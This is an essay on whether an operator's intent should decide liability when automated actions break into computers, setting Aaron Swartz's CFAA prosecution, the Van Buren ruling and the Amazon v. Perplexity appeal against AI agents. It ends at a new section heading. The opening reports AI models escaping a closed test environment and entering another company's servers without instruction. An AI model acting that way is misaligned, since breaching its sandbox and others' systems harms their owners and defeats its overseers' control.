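# The Aaron Swartz prosecution and autonomous AI agents: should automated actions be judged by the operator's intent?

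## The question and the computer-misuse law behind it

In 2011 the United States charged Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, with computer crimes for running a script that downloaded millions of academic articles. A script is a program whose steps its author writes in advance. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its AI models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, without direct instruction from a person (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). The models were working as an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to choose its own steps towards a goal and carry them out on computers. Anthropic reported similar intrusions a few days later, and commentators asked why prosecutors had pursued Swartz but not the companies.

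The complaint raises the general question of whether courts and the public should treat a program's unauthorized entry into a computer as something its operator did, and whether the operator's intent should decide the blame. The operator is the person or company that starts the program and gives it its task. The developer is whoever built the program or trained the model. In the OpenAI case, one company was both.

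Whose act the entry was and whose state of mind counts are separate questions. Someone who mistypes an address and lands on a stranger's private server has entered it without intending to. One simple answer to the first question is the extension view, which holds that whatever software does, the person who ran it does. That view may be right about the act, but it leaves open what the person was thinking.

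Both problems came up at an appeal hearing in June 2026. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser assistant that shops on Amazon's site at its users' direction. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, the judges wanted to know whether the AI agents or their users had "accessed" the site, and whether Perplexity had the unlawful "intent". Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

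### The act and the mental element

Most crimes consist of a forbidden act together with a guilty mind. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's phrase for this, the "concurrence of an evil-meaning mind with an evil-doing hand". Lawyers call the state of mind that the prosecution must prove *mens rea*, or the mental element. Requiring it reserves punishment for people who deserve it and helps to grade how much they deserve.

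The usual way of sorting mental states comes from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute first produced in 1962. It has five levels. To illustrate all five, suppose a technician runs a program that scans the computers on a hospital's network, and the scan crashes the booking server.

- Purpose: the technician ran the scan in order to crash the server.
- Knowledge: the technician only wanted a list of the machines, but the same scan has crashed the same server every time before, so a crash was practically certain.
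- Recklessness: the technician knew that old servers often crash under this scan, had no good reason to run it during clinic hours, and ran it anyway.
- Negligence: the technician never thought about a crash, though any careful technician would have.
- Strict liability: a law punishes anyone whose program takes a hospital server offline, and the technician's thoughts are irrelevant.

Strict liability is unusual in criminal law. The Congressional Research Service describes a limited group of strict-liability offences, generally involving things like explosives and toxic substances, which are dangerous enough to alert people that the state probably regulates them. Foster (2021) points out in *Mens Rea* that negligence is also uncommon in federal crimes. When Congress omits the mental element from a criminal statute, courts ordinarily presume that it wanted one.

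The Model Penal Code's ranking of mental states is only a guide to federal law, because Congress never adopted the Code. A national commission that reviewed the federal criminal statutes after 1966 found 78 different terms for mental states in the main criminal title alone. Words such as "intentionally" have no general federal definition. Foster loosely groups "intent" with "knowledge" and "willfulness", which all involve either awareness of something or a conscious purpose to bring it about.

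Under the Code, each element of an offence can carry its own mental state, which matters more for computer crime than the names of the levels. The Code divides elements into conduct, the circumstances of the conduct, and its results. In a break-in, entering the computer is the conduct, the lack of permission is a circumstance, and a crashed server is a result. A person might intend to enter, be mistaken about permission, and be reckless about the crash. Saying that a hacking offence "requires intent" or "covers recklessness" therefore means little unless one knows which element the mental state applies to.

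### What the statute covers

The main federal law against computer misuse is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of Title 18 of the US Code. It is one of several tools for prosecutors (Berris, 2023, *Cybercrime and the Law*), but it deals most directly with break-ins. Congress passed the first version in 1984 and gave it its present name in 1986. Representative William Hughes, a leading sponsor, had in mind the "technologically sophisticated" criminal who breaks into computerised files, according to *Criminalizing Hacking, not Dating* (Thaw, 2013). Later amendments and court rulings extended the law far beyond that kind of case.

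The text of the law on govinfo, the federal government's publishing service, lists seven groups of offences. Several (espionage, trafficking in passwords, extortion) have little to do with Swartz or AI agents. Below are the provisions that could matter, along with the civil claim that lets a victim sue.

| Provision | Act | Mental element | Harm or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 1030(a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access | Intent, for the access | Obtaining information; no damage needed |
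| § 1030(a)(4) | The same kinds of access to a protected computer, in furtherance of a fraud | Knowledge, plus intent to defraud | Obtaining something of value |
| § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Transmitting a program, code or command | Knowledge, for the transmission; intent, for the damage | Damage |
| § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Accessing a protected computer without authorisation | Intent, for the access; recklessness, for the damage | Damage |
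| § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Accessing a protected computer without authorisation | Intent, for the access; none stated for the damage | Damage and loss |
| § 1030(g), civil claim | Any violation of the section | Whatever the violation requires | Damage or loss, plus one of five listed factors |

Under the statute, a "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which covers practically every machine on the internet. "Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems. "Loss" covers a victim's reasonable costs, including those of investigating the intrusion and restoring data or systems. An intruder who copies files and leaves everything running may therefore cause no "damage" but a large "loss".

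The subsection opens with "whoever", and the statute defines a "person" to include corporations, so a company can commit these offences. Software probably cannot commit them, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, called Perplexity's shopping assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" when it ruled for the company in August 2026 (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). If other courts agree, any defendant in an AI break-in will have to be a human being or a company.

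Maximum sentences are higher for more culpable mental states. For a first offence that causes one of the serious harms the statute lists, such as $5,000 of loss within a year, intentional damage under (a)(5)(A) carries up to ten years in prison and reckless damage under (a)(5)(B) up to five. The maximum is one year under (a)(5)(C), which specifies no mental state for the damage. Obtaining information under (a)(2) also carries up to one year, or up to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, acted to further another crime or a tort, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. Motive, meaning a person's further reason for acting, can therefore raise the maximum sentence even though the basic offence does not depend on it.

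### Where recklessness comes in, and where it does not

An operator whose AI agent broke into a computer unasked will usually not have planned to defraud anyone or wanted to damage anything, which rules out (a)(4) and (a)(5)(A). That leaves a prosecutor with (a)(2), which protects information, and (a)(5)(B) and (C), which cover unintended damage. All three begin with the words "intentionally accesses".

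The recklessness in (a)(5)(B) concerns the damage, and it matters only once someone has intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Cohen and colleagues, defence lawyers writing for corporate clients, describe the provision as having a "built-in recklessness standard". They suggest that a prosecutor could call it reckless to run a highly capable model on hacking tasks with its safeguards off and a route, however narrow, to the internet. Perhaps it was, but showing that the company was reckless would not prove that it meant to enter Hugging Face's servers.

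A prosecutor could argue that the company intended its models to break into computers, since that was the point of the test, and that it doesn't matter which computers they were. The company would reply that it meant the models to break into its own test machines, with its permission. Cohen and colleagues wrote on 3 August 2026 that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. The Perplexity ruling came out the next day, but it depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers and did not set a general test for intent.

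For most of the statute's history, its critics thought the intent requirement did too little to limit liability. Thaw noted that some courts had called the distinction it drew trivial, almost a tautology. People hardly ever open a file or log in to a website by accident, so the word "intentionally" excludes almost nobody. Thaw wanted Congress to require prosecutors to show also that the defendant meant the action to result in unauthorised access and reasonably should have known that the terms of use forbade it. The access would also have to further some other unlawful act or one of a list of specific computer crimes. The proposal was meant to protect ordinary people who break a website's rules.

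The law's existing intent requirement may matter a great deal when an AI agent enters a computer, because the operator may never have heard of that computer and may learn of the entry days later from a log. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, describes hacking law as assuming that a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that lawmakers and legal experts are divided over whether to rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, regulation by the Federal Trade Commission, or new federal law.

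A civil suit faces the same difficulty. Section 1030(g) lets a victim recover compensation from "the violator", so the victim must first prove a violation, including its mental element. The victim must also show one of five factors, the most widely useful being a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. Cohen and colleagues think damages may be possible on theories of "recklessness or foreseeability". Foreseeability alone seems too weak, since none of the offences in the table consists of failing to foresee something. Section 1030(g) also bars claims for negligent design or manufacture of software, and a victim of a badly controlled agent might most naturally want to make a similar claim against its developer. Other bodies of law, such as ordinary negligence law, have no such bar.

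### What counts as authorisation

All the offences of access depend on a lack of permission, but the CFAA defines only part of what that means. It does not define access "without authorization". It defines "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to a computer to obtain or alter information that one "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". For years, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a person could commit this offence by using a computer for a forbidden purpose, such as one that broke an employer's computer-use policy. They still disagreed when prosecutors charged Swartz.

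The Supreme Court took up the issue in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, accepted a bribe to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had access to the database through his job, but department policy allowed him to use it only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA. The Supreme Court ruled for him six to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to that person. Van Buren was entitled to access the licence plate database, so using it for a corrupt reason did not violate the statute.

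Much of the opinion concerns the word "so" in "entitled so to obtain". The government read it as covering any limit on the circumstances in which a person may obtain information. Mann (2021), in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*, highlights Barrett's example of an employee who, under that reading, could lawfully open a folder in the morning for a permitted purpose but commit a crime by opening it again in the afternoon for a forbidden one. Barrett also worried that the government's reading would make criminals of many people, including anyone who embellished an online-dating profile against the site's rules.

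The Court replaced purpose with what it called a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", under which a person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a given area of it. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, reads this as settling that the CFAA is basically a trespass law, in which the wrong is getting past a closed gate. Ohm, in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, concludes that once an owner has let someone into part of a computer, the owner cannot use the CFAA to police why that person is there. On this reading, planning to publish or sell what one downloads does not by itself make the downloading unauthorised.

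In one footnote, the Court expressly left open whether the gate test depends only on technological barriers or also on "limits contained in contracts or policies". In another, it seemed to favour authentication, which means checking a user's credentials, such as a password. Kerr prefers authentication as the test and wants courts to separate real barriers from "speed bumps", though he admits that the line can be subtle and depends partly on social expectations.

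Ohm disagrees about what should count as a closed gate. He argues that a password has legal force only because the law gives it some, and that a letter telling a particular person to stay out deserves the same force. The argument has some merit, because a letter addressed to a named user can be much clearer than a technical block. But Ohm does not extend it to websites' terms of use. He predicts that courts will rarely if ever find a closed gate in those terms alone, because users seldom read them and because the terms in past cases restricted how or why people used a site rather than which parts they could enter. He gives bans on collecting information by "automated means" as an example. A prosecution that rested only on such a ban would be hard to sustain after *Van Buren*.

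AI agents have brought the issue back. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the trial court in Amazon's case found in March 2026 that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon had not given it, regardless of what Amazon's customers had allowed. The Ninth Circuit set aside the resulting order without deciding whether the trial court was right about authorisation. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit did not need to decide this because it had found that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers at all.

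The July 2026 break-ins are much easier to judge on this point than a script that copies too much, too fast, from a collection its operator is allowed to read. An agent that exploits a security flaw to get into a company's private servers has gone past a closed gate, on both Kerr's view and Ohm's.

### A script that obeyed and an agent that chose

With a script, the dispute is likely to be about permission, because the author chose the steps and, bugs aside, can seldom deny intending them. When an AI agent breaks into a private server, the lack of permission may be obvious, so the dispute is about whether anyone intended the access. The operator chose the agent's goal, tools and surroundings but did not specify the break-in.

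Applying the same statute to both cases can test the extension view, which holds that an operator does whatever its software does. If that view is right, both acts should count as the operator's, even though Swartz's program followed instructions and OpenAI's models devised their own. The difference could still matter a great deal to the mental element, because an operator can intend every step of a script it writes but cannot intend in the same way a step it never thought of. Anyone who wants the operator's liability to be the same in both cases has to explain either where the missing intent comes from or why the law should not require it.

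The comparison is a limited test. Prosecutors charged Swartz, an individual, ten years before *Van Buren*, while the operators of 2026 are large companies subject to a narrower reading of the same Act. A difference in how the government treated them could come from the change in the law, the evidence, a prosecutor's discretion or the software's autonomy.

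## What Aaron Swartz did and how he was charged

Aaron Swartz was 24 when police arrested him in January 2011. As a young teenager he had helped develop RSS, a format websites use to publish updates, and at 19 he had started and sold a web-publishing company. He later co-founded Demand Progress, a group that campaigned on civil liberties. In 2010 he joined Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics as a research fellow to study political corruption.

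Harvard gave Swartz access to JSTOR, a non-profit digital library of more than a thousand academic journals, so he could lawfully read the articles at the centre of the case. But he downloaded them through the network of the nearby Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he held no position. The most detailed account is *Report to the President* (Abelson, Diamond and colleagues, 2013), a review that MIT commissioned after his death. Two of the three reviewers were MIT professors, which is a reason for some caution about their view of MIT's conduct. Their account of the sequence of events mostly agrees with the prosecutors'.

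MIT's network was unusually open. Visitors could use the wired network for up to fourteen days a year by entering a name and an email address, and could use the wireless network without registering. Any computer on either network could open JSTOR. Nobody has established why Swartz used MIT's network instead of his own Harvard account. Abelson and colleagues report that Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who directed the Safra Center, suggested Swartz wanted to avoid making trouble for Lessig and the Center.

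### The downloads and the blocks

On 24 September 2010 Swartz bought a laptop, connected it to the network in MIT's Building 16 and registered as a guest under the name "Gary Host", with a disposable email address. Between 5 p.m. the next day and 4 a.m. the following morning, his script downloaded more than 450,000 articles from 560 journals. The traffic overloaded a JSTOR server.

JSTOR's engineers blocked the laptop's IP address, the number that tells a network where to send data. Swartz gave the laptop a new address, one digit higher, and carried on. JSTOR then blocked more than 250 IP addresses at MIT, and MIT barred the laptop by its MAC address, which identifies a computer's network hardware and normally stays the same, though a user can change it in software. On 2 October Swartz changed the last character of the MAC address and registered again as Gary Host.

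A week later he ran the downloads on two computers at once. They obtained only about 8,000 articles before JSTOR noticed, but according to Abelson and colleagues they set off a series of failures that took down half the servers in one JSTOR data centre. Engineers feared that the service might fail worldwide. JSTOR responded by cutting off all of MIT for three days.

MIT then prepared a system that would limit JSTOR access to its own students and staff and require guests to use library computers. It could have switched the system on that October, but JSTOR asked for time to add a notice explaining the change to users. The system went live on 10 January 2011, four days after Swartz's arrest. Guests in general therefore had permission to use JSTOR from MIT's network throughout the period of the downloads, except on days when JSTOR had blocked all or part of the campus.

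Swartz started again in late November, at a slower pace that JSTOR's monitoring missed. According to the prosecutors, he went into a wiring closet in the basement of Building 16, plugged the laptop into the network equipment and assigned it two IP addresses himself, which bypassed guest registration. He hid the laptop under a box. JSTOR noticed the downloads on 26 December and blocked a range of addresses, but left one of Swartz's open so that it could send him strings of zeros and meaningless articles. His other address was outside the blocked range, and he kept downloading real articles through it without JSTOR realising. This last run produced about 4.3 million downloads, bringing the total to about 4.8 million, or 80 per cent of JSTOR's database.

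An MIT network engineer traced the laptop to the closet on 4 January 2011 and found it under a box. Police left it running and had a camera installed, which soon filmed a man changing the hard drive. He came back on 6 January, covering his face with a bicycle helmet, and took the laptop. That afternoon an MIT police officer recognised him cycling through Cambridge. Swartz ran, but two MIT officers and a Secret Service agent caught and arrested him, which was when MIT first learned who he was.

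### What the script decided

The script, called keepgrabbing.py, made no substantive decisions. In *The Truth about Aaron Swartz’s “Crime”*, Alex Stamos (2013), a computer-security specialist whom the defence had hired as an expert witness, describes a handful of basic programs that found the web addresses of articles and requested each file with a standard download tool. He writes that the effect was the same as right-clicking on a link and choosing "Save As". Swartz had chosen the library and the method, and the program repeated the steps he had written. He also dealt with the obstacles himself, choosing the false names, disguising the laptop's hardware address and carrying the laptop into the closet.

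On these facts the extension view is easy to accept. Neither side suggested that the program, rather than the person who ran it, was responsible for the downloads. The prosecutors also accused Swartz of aiding and abetting someone else, but they didn't identify that person, and Abelson and colleagues knew of no basis for the accusation. The prosecutors treated the program as evidence of what Swartz was thinking. In the *Indictment* filed in the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts in July 2011, they alleged that he had designed it to "sidestep or confuse" JSTOR's efforts to stop bulk downloading. In the *Superseding Indictment* (2012), which replaced the first, they added that its design made one person's many requests look like single requests from many people.

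Abelson and colleagues report two details that support that reading. JSTOR normally showed a page about its terms of use and made the user click to accept them before a download, which also slowed automated requests. Swartz's script included a setting that skipped this step. After each download, the laptop also deleted JSTOR's cookie, the small file a website uses to recognise a returning visitor, and then reconnected. JSTOR's engineers thought they were dealing with thousands of machines.

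A prosecutor could reasonably argue that anyone who wrote those lines must have known that the library limits bulk copying. That inference depends on a person having written them. If an AI agent had come up with the same trick, the code would be poor evidence of what the operator knew or wanted.

### The charges

Massachusetts prosecutors first charged Swartz with breaking and entering. In November 2011 they obtained a state indictment on six felony counts. They dropped those charges in March 2012 after federal authorities would not hand over evidence that state law required the prosecutors to share with the defence. In the more serious federal case, a grand jury indicted him on four counts on 14 July 2011, then on thirteen counts in a superseding indictment on 12 September 2012.

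| Charge | Counts, July 2011 | Counts, September 2012 | Mental element | Maximum per count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343) | 1 | 2 | Intent to defraud | 20 years |
| Computer fraud (CFAA, (a)(4)) | 1 | 5 | Knowledge, for the access; intent to defraud | 5 years |
| Unlawfully obtaining information (CFAA, (a)(2)) | 1 | 5 | Intent, for the access | 5 years |
| Recklessly damaging a protected computer (CFAA, (a)(5)(B)) | 1 | 1 | Intent, for the access; recklessness, for the damage | 5 years |

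Wire fraud, a general federal crime that long predates the CFAA, covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception using interstate electronic communications. The alleged deception was mainly the false names, the changed addresses, the hidden laptop and the script's imitation of many users. Prosecutors also claimed that Swartz had made himself look like a member of MIT by using its network. This claim seems weak, because prosecutors acknowledged in the same indictment that MIT gave its guests the same access to JSTOR as its own students and staff.

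The computer-fraud counts combined that alleged deception with unauthorised access to a computer. The counts of obtaining information did not require deception. They would normally have been misdemeanours, but prosecutors made them felonies by valuing the articles at more than $5,000.

The last charge matters most for the comparison with AI agents because it did not require Swartz to have wanted to harm anything. Prosecutors alleged that he intentionally entered the systems and recklessly damaged them on or about 9 October 2010, the day of the server failures. They would have had to show that he knew he was running a serious risk of disrupting JSTOR's service. JSTOR had tried to warn him in September by sending the laptop a page headed "Access Suspended", but that page concerned excessive downloading and did not mention overloaded servers. He may not have seen it, since the script was making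 the requests. The prosecution's better argument was probably that an experienced programmer who is blocked after downloading 450,000 files overnight can guess why, and should not return with a second computer.

The charge also required one of several listed kinds of serious harm, such as losses of at least $5,000. Abelson and colleagues found far less than that at MIT, where the only extra expenses were a surveillance camera and the copying of documents. Their calculation leaves out the time of salaried staff, whom MIT would have paid anyway. But JSTOR's costs counted too, and prosecutors had separately alleged damage to at least ten computers, which would have been enough on its own.

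### The 35-year maximum and the plea talks

When the court unsealed the first indictment, prosecutors announced that Swartz faced up to 35 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Their press release, *Alleged Hacker Charged with Stealing Over Four Million Documents from MIT Network* (US Department of Justice, 2011), quoted Carmen Ortiz, the US Attorney for Massachusetts, as saying, "Stealing is stealing whether you use a computer command or a crowbar".

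The 35-year figure is the sum of the maximum sentences for the four counts, twenty years for wire fraud and five for each of the others. The maximums in the superseding indictment add up to 95 years. Prosecutors had mostly recharged the conduct in the original counts as separate events on separate dates, and Swartz had done nothing new between the two indictments.

Neither total was a realistic forecast. Federal judges start from sentencing guidelines, which depend much more on the value of what the defendant tried to take than on the number of counts. Abelson and colleagues estimated a guideline sentence of about seven years after a conviction at trial. Prosecutors discussed far shorter terms for a guilty plea, though the two sides remember the early offers differently. The US Attorney's Office told the reviewers that it had first offered three months in prison if Swartz pleaded guilty to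 one felony. Andrew Good, Swartz's first lawyer, recalled a first offer of thirteen months, and William Kettlewell, another of his lawyers, recalled an offer of six months before the indictment.

After the indictment, one plea offer would have let prosecutors ask for up to six months in prison while the defence argued for probation. Another would have limited the prosecutors' request to four months or less if Swartz gave up the right to argue for no jail time. He rejected every offer. His lawyers said that prosecutors always insisted on a felony conviction and never guaranteed that he would stay out of prison.

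Ortiz later said that her office had never sought the maximum and would have recommended six months in a low-security setting. Critics who treat 35 years as the likely sentence are mistaken, but the six months were conditional on Swartz pleading guilty. If he believed he was innocent and wanted a jury to decide, he had to risk a much longer sentence. Elliot Peters, his last lawyer, complained to the Justice Department that the lead prosecutor, Stephen Heymann, had threatened to seek seven years, fourteen times as long, if Swartz refused to plead guilty.

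Splitting the charges made a trial riskier in another way. The defence lawyer Jennifer Granick pointed out in an article published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2013) that each count gives the prosecution another chance to win. A judge sentencing a defendant on one count can usually also consider the rest of the conduct, including conduct of which the jury acquitted him. Under the Justice Department's own manual, prosecutors were supposed to bring as few charges as justice required.

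Swartz died by suicide in New York on 11 January 2013, aged 26. His trial had been due to start in April. Prosecutors dismissed the charges after his death, so no court ruled on whether they fitted what he had done.

### The dispute over the charges

Orin Kerr, the computer-crime scholar cited above on *Van Buren*, examined the indictment within days of Swartz's death. He concluded that prosecutors had read the law fairly and that the charges were "pretty much what any good federal prosecutor would have charged". He also criticised the law itself. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *More on the Swartz Prosecution* (2013) quotes his complaint that felony liability under the statute "is triggered much too easily". The post accepts his reading of the law and his criticism of it, but finds his defence of Ortiz's decisions less convincing. James Boyle, a Duke law professor, replied that Kerr had played down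 facts in Swartz's favour.

Whether Kerr was right about the law depends largely on the blocks that JSTOR and MIT used to try to shut Swartz out, which he got around. If he had only broken JSTOR's rules against automated downloading, the case would have rested on terms of use, and courts already disagreed about whether breaking such terms could be a crime.

Granick (2013), in *Towards Learning from Losing Aaron Swartz*, argued that Swartz had committed no crime. Harvard and MIT allowed him to download JSTOR articles for free, so a conviction would have required distinguishing "between downloading and downloading really, really fast". She also objected that the CFAA lets a computer's owner decide what is criminal on it, whereas other criminal laws punish wrongs that society as a whole has recognised. She admitted that hiding a laptop and covering one's face look suspicious, but argued that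 they do not prove the access was unlawful.

Kerr had proposed years earlier that the statute should cover only people who get round technical restrictions, and Granick acknowledged that Swartz's change of MAC address might qualify even under that narrower rule. She answered that he was still a permitted user of both MIT's network and JSTOR, and that the statute "doesn't regulate the means of computer access". Her answer is convincing for the first night, when nobody had yet tried to stop him, but less so for October, when MIT had cancelled the laptop's registration and he had disguised the machine to get a new one.

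Stamos disputed the charges on technical grounds. He said that in twelve years of professional work he had never seen a network as open as MIT's, and that MIT's head of network security had told him it was open on purpose. He argued that many people who use airport wifi also give throwaway email addresses or change their MAC addresses. He would have told the jury that Swartz had been "inconsiderate", like someone who checks out every library book that a class needs.

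The MIT review casts doubt on some of Stamos's other claims. He wrote that JSTOR could not warn a heavy user, but JSTOR had sent the laptop a warning page. He also wrote that the government had provided no evidence of harm apart from "silly overreactions" such as cutting off the campus. The reviewers, who spoke to JSTOR after the case had ended, describe an overloaded server in September and multiple failures in October, before JSTOR cut MIT off. Stamos may have been right about what the prosecutors had shown the defence when he wrote, but the harm seems to have been real. His point about openness still stands, and it bears directly on whether Swartz had permission.

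Lessig, a friend of Swartz, was angrier about the decision to prosecute than about the reading of the statute. Farrell (2013), in *MIT and Aaron Swartz*, quotes him as saying that JSTOR, to its credit, had asked the government to drop the case, but that MIT had not been as clear, which gave the prosecutor "the excuse he needed". Farrell had heard from others who tried to help Swartz that the Justice Department would have struggled to continue if MIT had said that his acts were not felonies.

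MIT's lawyers believed the opposite. After a call with Heymann in August 2012, they judged their chances of influencing the outcome to be "slim to none". But MIT decided who could use its network, so its opinion of its own rules was more than a plea for mercy. Such an opinion had made a difference in 1994, when the same US Attorney's Office was investigating an MIT student named David LaMacchia. Abelson and colleagues report that MIT told prosecutors his use of the network was not unauthorised, and they pursued other charges instead. MIT might not have been able to say the same of Swartz, since a guest is in a weaker position than an enrolled student, but nobody asked it and it did not volunteer an answer.

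The reviewers suggest asking what would have happened if Swartz, with the same plan in mind, had gone to an MIT library, shown his identification and asked to log on as a guest. If the staff would have let him, then perhaps he was authorised to use the network, however improperly he went about it. A Cambridge detective told the reviewers that he had asked several times whether the laptop had permission to be in the closet, and that MIT staff had said no. But that answer didn't settle whether Swartz himself had permission to use the network, and MIT had only ever blocked the laptop.

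When the reviewers asked five of MIT's network staff whether Swartz had been authorised, one said probably yes and another said no, at least once MIT had begun trying to disconnect him. A third thought he was authorised as a guest but his method was not. The other two said it was unclear or had no yes-or-no answer. Since the people who ran the network disagreed, a jury might well have had reasonable doubt about the counts concerning MIT. JSTOR had its own terms and blocks, and the reviewers took no position on the counts concerning JSTOR.

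### Aaron's Law

In January 2013 Representative Zoe Lofgren proposed a bill that became known as Aaron's Law. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *The Impact of "Aaron's Law" on Aaron Swartz's Case*, a draft provided that breaking a website's terms of service, an acceptable-use policy or a similar agreement would not alone count as unauthorised access or wire fraud. Librarians had reason to want such a rule because, as *Library licensing and criminal law* warned, the licences they signed with publishers could become the basis of criminal charges against their readers, even if the library and the publisher preferred to settle privately.

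Congress never passed the bill. Kerr thought it would have made no difference to Swartz's case, and Marcia Hofmann of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, seemed to agree, though Lessig did not. Kerr's view is more convincing, because the draft protected people who had only broken an agreement, and prosecutors also accused Swartz of evading blocks.

### The counts after *Van Buren*

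*Van Buren* achieved some of what Aaron's Law was meant to do, and it would have weakened the first indictment more than the second. In July 2011 prosecutors alleged both that Swartz had accessed computers without authorisation and that he had exceeded his authorised access. To support the claim of exceeded access, they could cite JSTOR's rules, which banned automated programs, the downloading of whole journal issues and anything beyond personal use. A court today would probably reject that claim if it rested on those rules alone, and Swartz's alleged plan to put the articles on file-sharing sites would not change that.

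By September 2012 the prosecutors had dropped this theory. They gave no public reason, but the Ninth Circuit had rejected a similar theory that April in *United States v. Nosal*, a case about an employer's computer-use policy. In the superseding indictment they also moved the start of the alleged unlawful access from 24 September 2010, the day Swartz first connected, to 26 September, the day after JSTOR first blocked him. They seem to have based the revised case on the blocks, which is roughly what *Van Buren* would have required nine years later.

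The ten counts of computer fraud and obtaining information would therefore depend on whether each block was a closed gate, and the answer could differ from one block to the next. The prosecution's case is stronger for October, because MIT had barred the laptop and Swartz disguised it to get back in. But Kerr's later distinction between real barriers and "speed bumps" gives the defence an argument, because MIT never checked who its guests were and anyone could register again under an invented name. A block that a user can evade by changing one character looks more like a speed bump than a password does. Ohm's view that a clear message to a particular person can close the gate would help the prosecution somewhat, although JSTOR sent its warning to a machine whose owner it could not identify.

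The later downloads are harder to classify. JSTOR had restored access for every MIT address in October, so in late November anyone on the network could use it. One of the JSTOR counts covers 27 December to 4 January, just after JSTOR's final block. But that block missed the second address, which the laptop already had, so Swartz could keep using it without getting round anything. The prosecution would do better to rely on MIT's limits for this period. MIT allowed guests fourteen days a year, and the downloads spanned about six weeks. Swartz also assigned his own addresses, which let him avoid the registration system that enforced the limit.

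The charge of reckless damage also requires access without authorisation, so it would face the same argument about the gate. But the charge concerns 9 October, when the prosecution's position on access was fairly strong. *Van Buren* might even help the prosecution on damage, because the Court described the statute as concerned with technological harms, and failing servers are a clear example. It would still be harder to prove that Swartz knew the risk.

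*Van Buren* would not affect the two wire-fraud counts, since wire fraud does not depend on authorisation. The defence could still argue that MIT did not care what name a guest typed in, and that JSTOR lost no property when someone copied its files. But these counts accounted for 40 of the 95 years, and a prosecutor could still have taken them to a jury after losing every CFAA count.

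## Intent, knowledge and motive

Swartz's supporters say he meant no harm. The AI companies can say that nobody there told a program to break into another company's servers. Both are claims about the operator's intent, but they concern different states of mind. Judging automated actions by intent could mean considering the operator's intent to access a computer, knowledge that the access is not permitted, intent to bring about a further result, or motive.

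### Four meanings of "intent"

Intent to access means the operator's purpose was to get into the computer. Anyone who points a script at a library's website and runs it has this intent, whether or not the library objects.

To know that access is not permitted, an operator must be aware of the facts that make it unauthorised, such as a cancelled account or a letter telling them to stay out, but doesn't need to know the law. An operator who reads the letter and wrongly believes that no statute forbids ignoring it still knows the relevant facts. If the letter went to the wrong address, the operator doesn't know them.

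An operator may also intend a further result once inside, such as defrauding the owner, crashing the server or publishing the files. Motive is the reason for wanting that result. Two people who plan to publish the same archive have the same intent even if one hopes to make money from advertising and the other thinks everyone should be able to read it.

The first three can be elements of an offence. The CFAA, in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, requires intentional access for the offence of obtaining information under (a)(2), and some of its other offences require intent to defraud, damage or extort. None of the offences in Swartz's indictments requires a plan to publish.

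It is less clear whether the CFAA requires knowledge that access is not permitted. A person commits the (a)(2) offence by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and "intentionally" could apply to the access alone or also to the lack of authorisation. Thaw thought the existing wording required only that a person intend the act that turns out to be unauthorised, so he wanted Congress to add a requirement about permission. The choice between these readings could decide the case of someone who honestly believes they have permission.

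Lawyers traditionally learn that motive is irrelevant to guilt. Nineteenth-century judges told juries that a religious or benevolent motive was no reason to acquit. In *Motive's Role in Criminal Punishment*, Hessick (2006) points out that the rule has exceptions. Prosecutors must prove motive for some offences, several defences depend on it, and judges have long considered it at sentencing. Hessick finds the law's treatment of motive inconsistent and argues for giving it a larger role. Under the CFAA, motive matters mainly to punishment, because acting for private financial gain can raise the maximum sentence. Prosecutors did not accuse Swartz of that. In the superseding indictment, filed in the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts, they relied instead on the value of the articles.

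### What Swartz knew and planned

Swartz clearly intended to access both MIT's network and JSTOR. What he knew about permission probably changed over time. On the first evening he was a registered guest on an open network and nobody had tried to stop him. By October he had changed the laptop's hardware address to get round a block, so he must have known that someone wanted the machine off the network. He could still have believed that he was welcome as a guest, and MIT staff later disagreed about whether he was. His friend Quinn Norton told Abelson and colleagues that the arrest shocked Swartz because he hadn't thought the downloading was a big deal, but he could have been shocked by the arrest even if he knew the downloading was forbidden.

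Prosecutors alleged that Swartz intended to defraud JSTOR and MIT and planned to put the articles on file-sharing sites, but nobody alleged that he wanted to crash JSTOR's servers. The superseding indictment describes the alleged file-sharing plan in one sentence and offers no supporting evidence. *Library licensing and criminal law* had already noted the same lack of evidence in the first indictment. As far as the MIT reviewers knew, Swartz never said after his arrest what he had meant to do with the articles.

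### The manifesto as evidence

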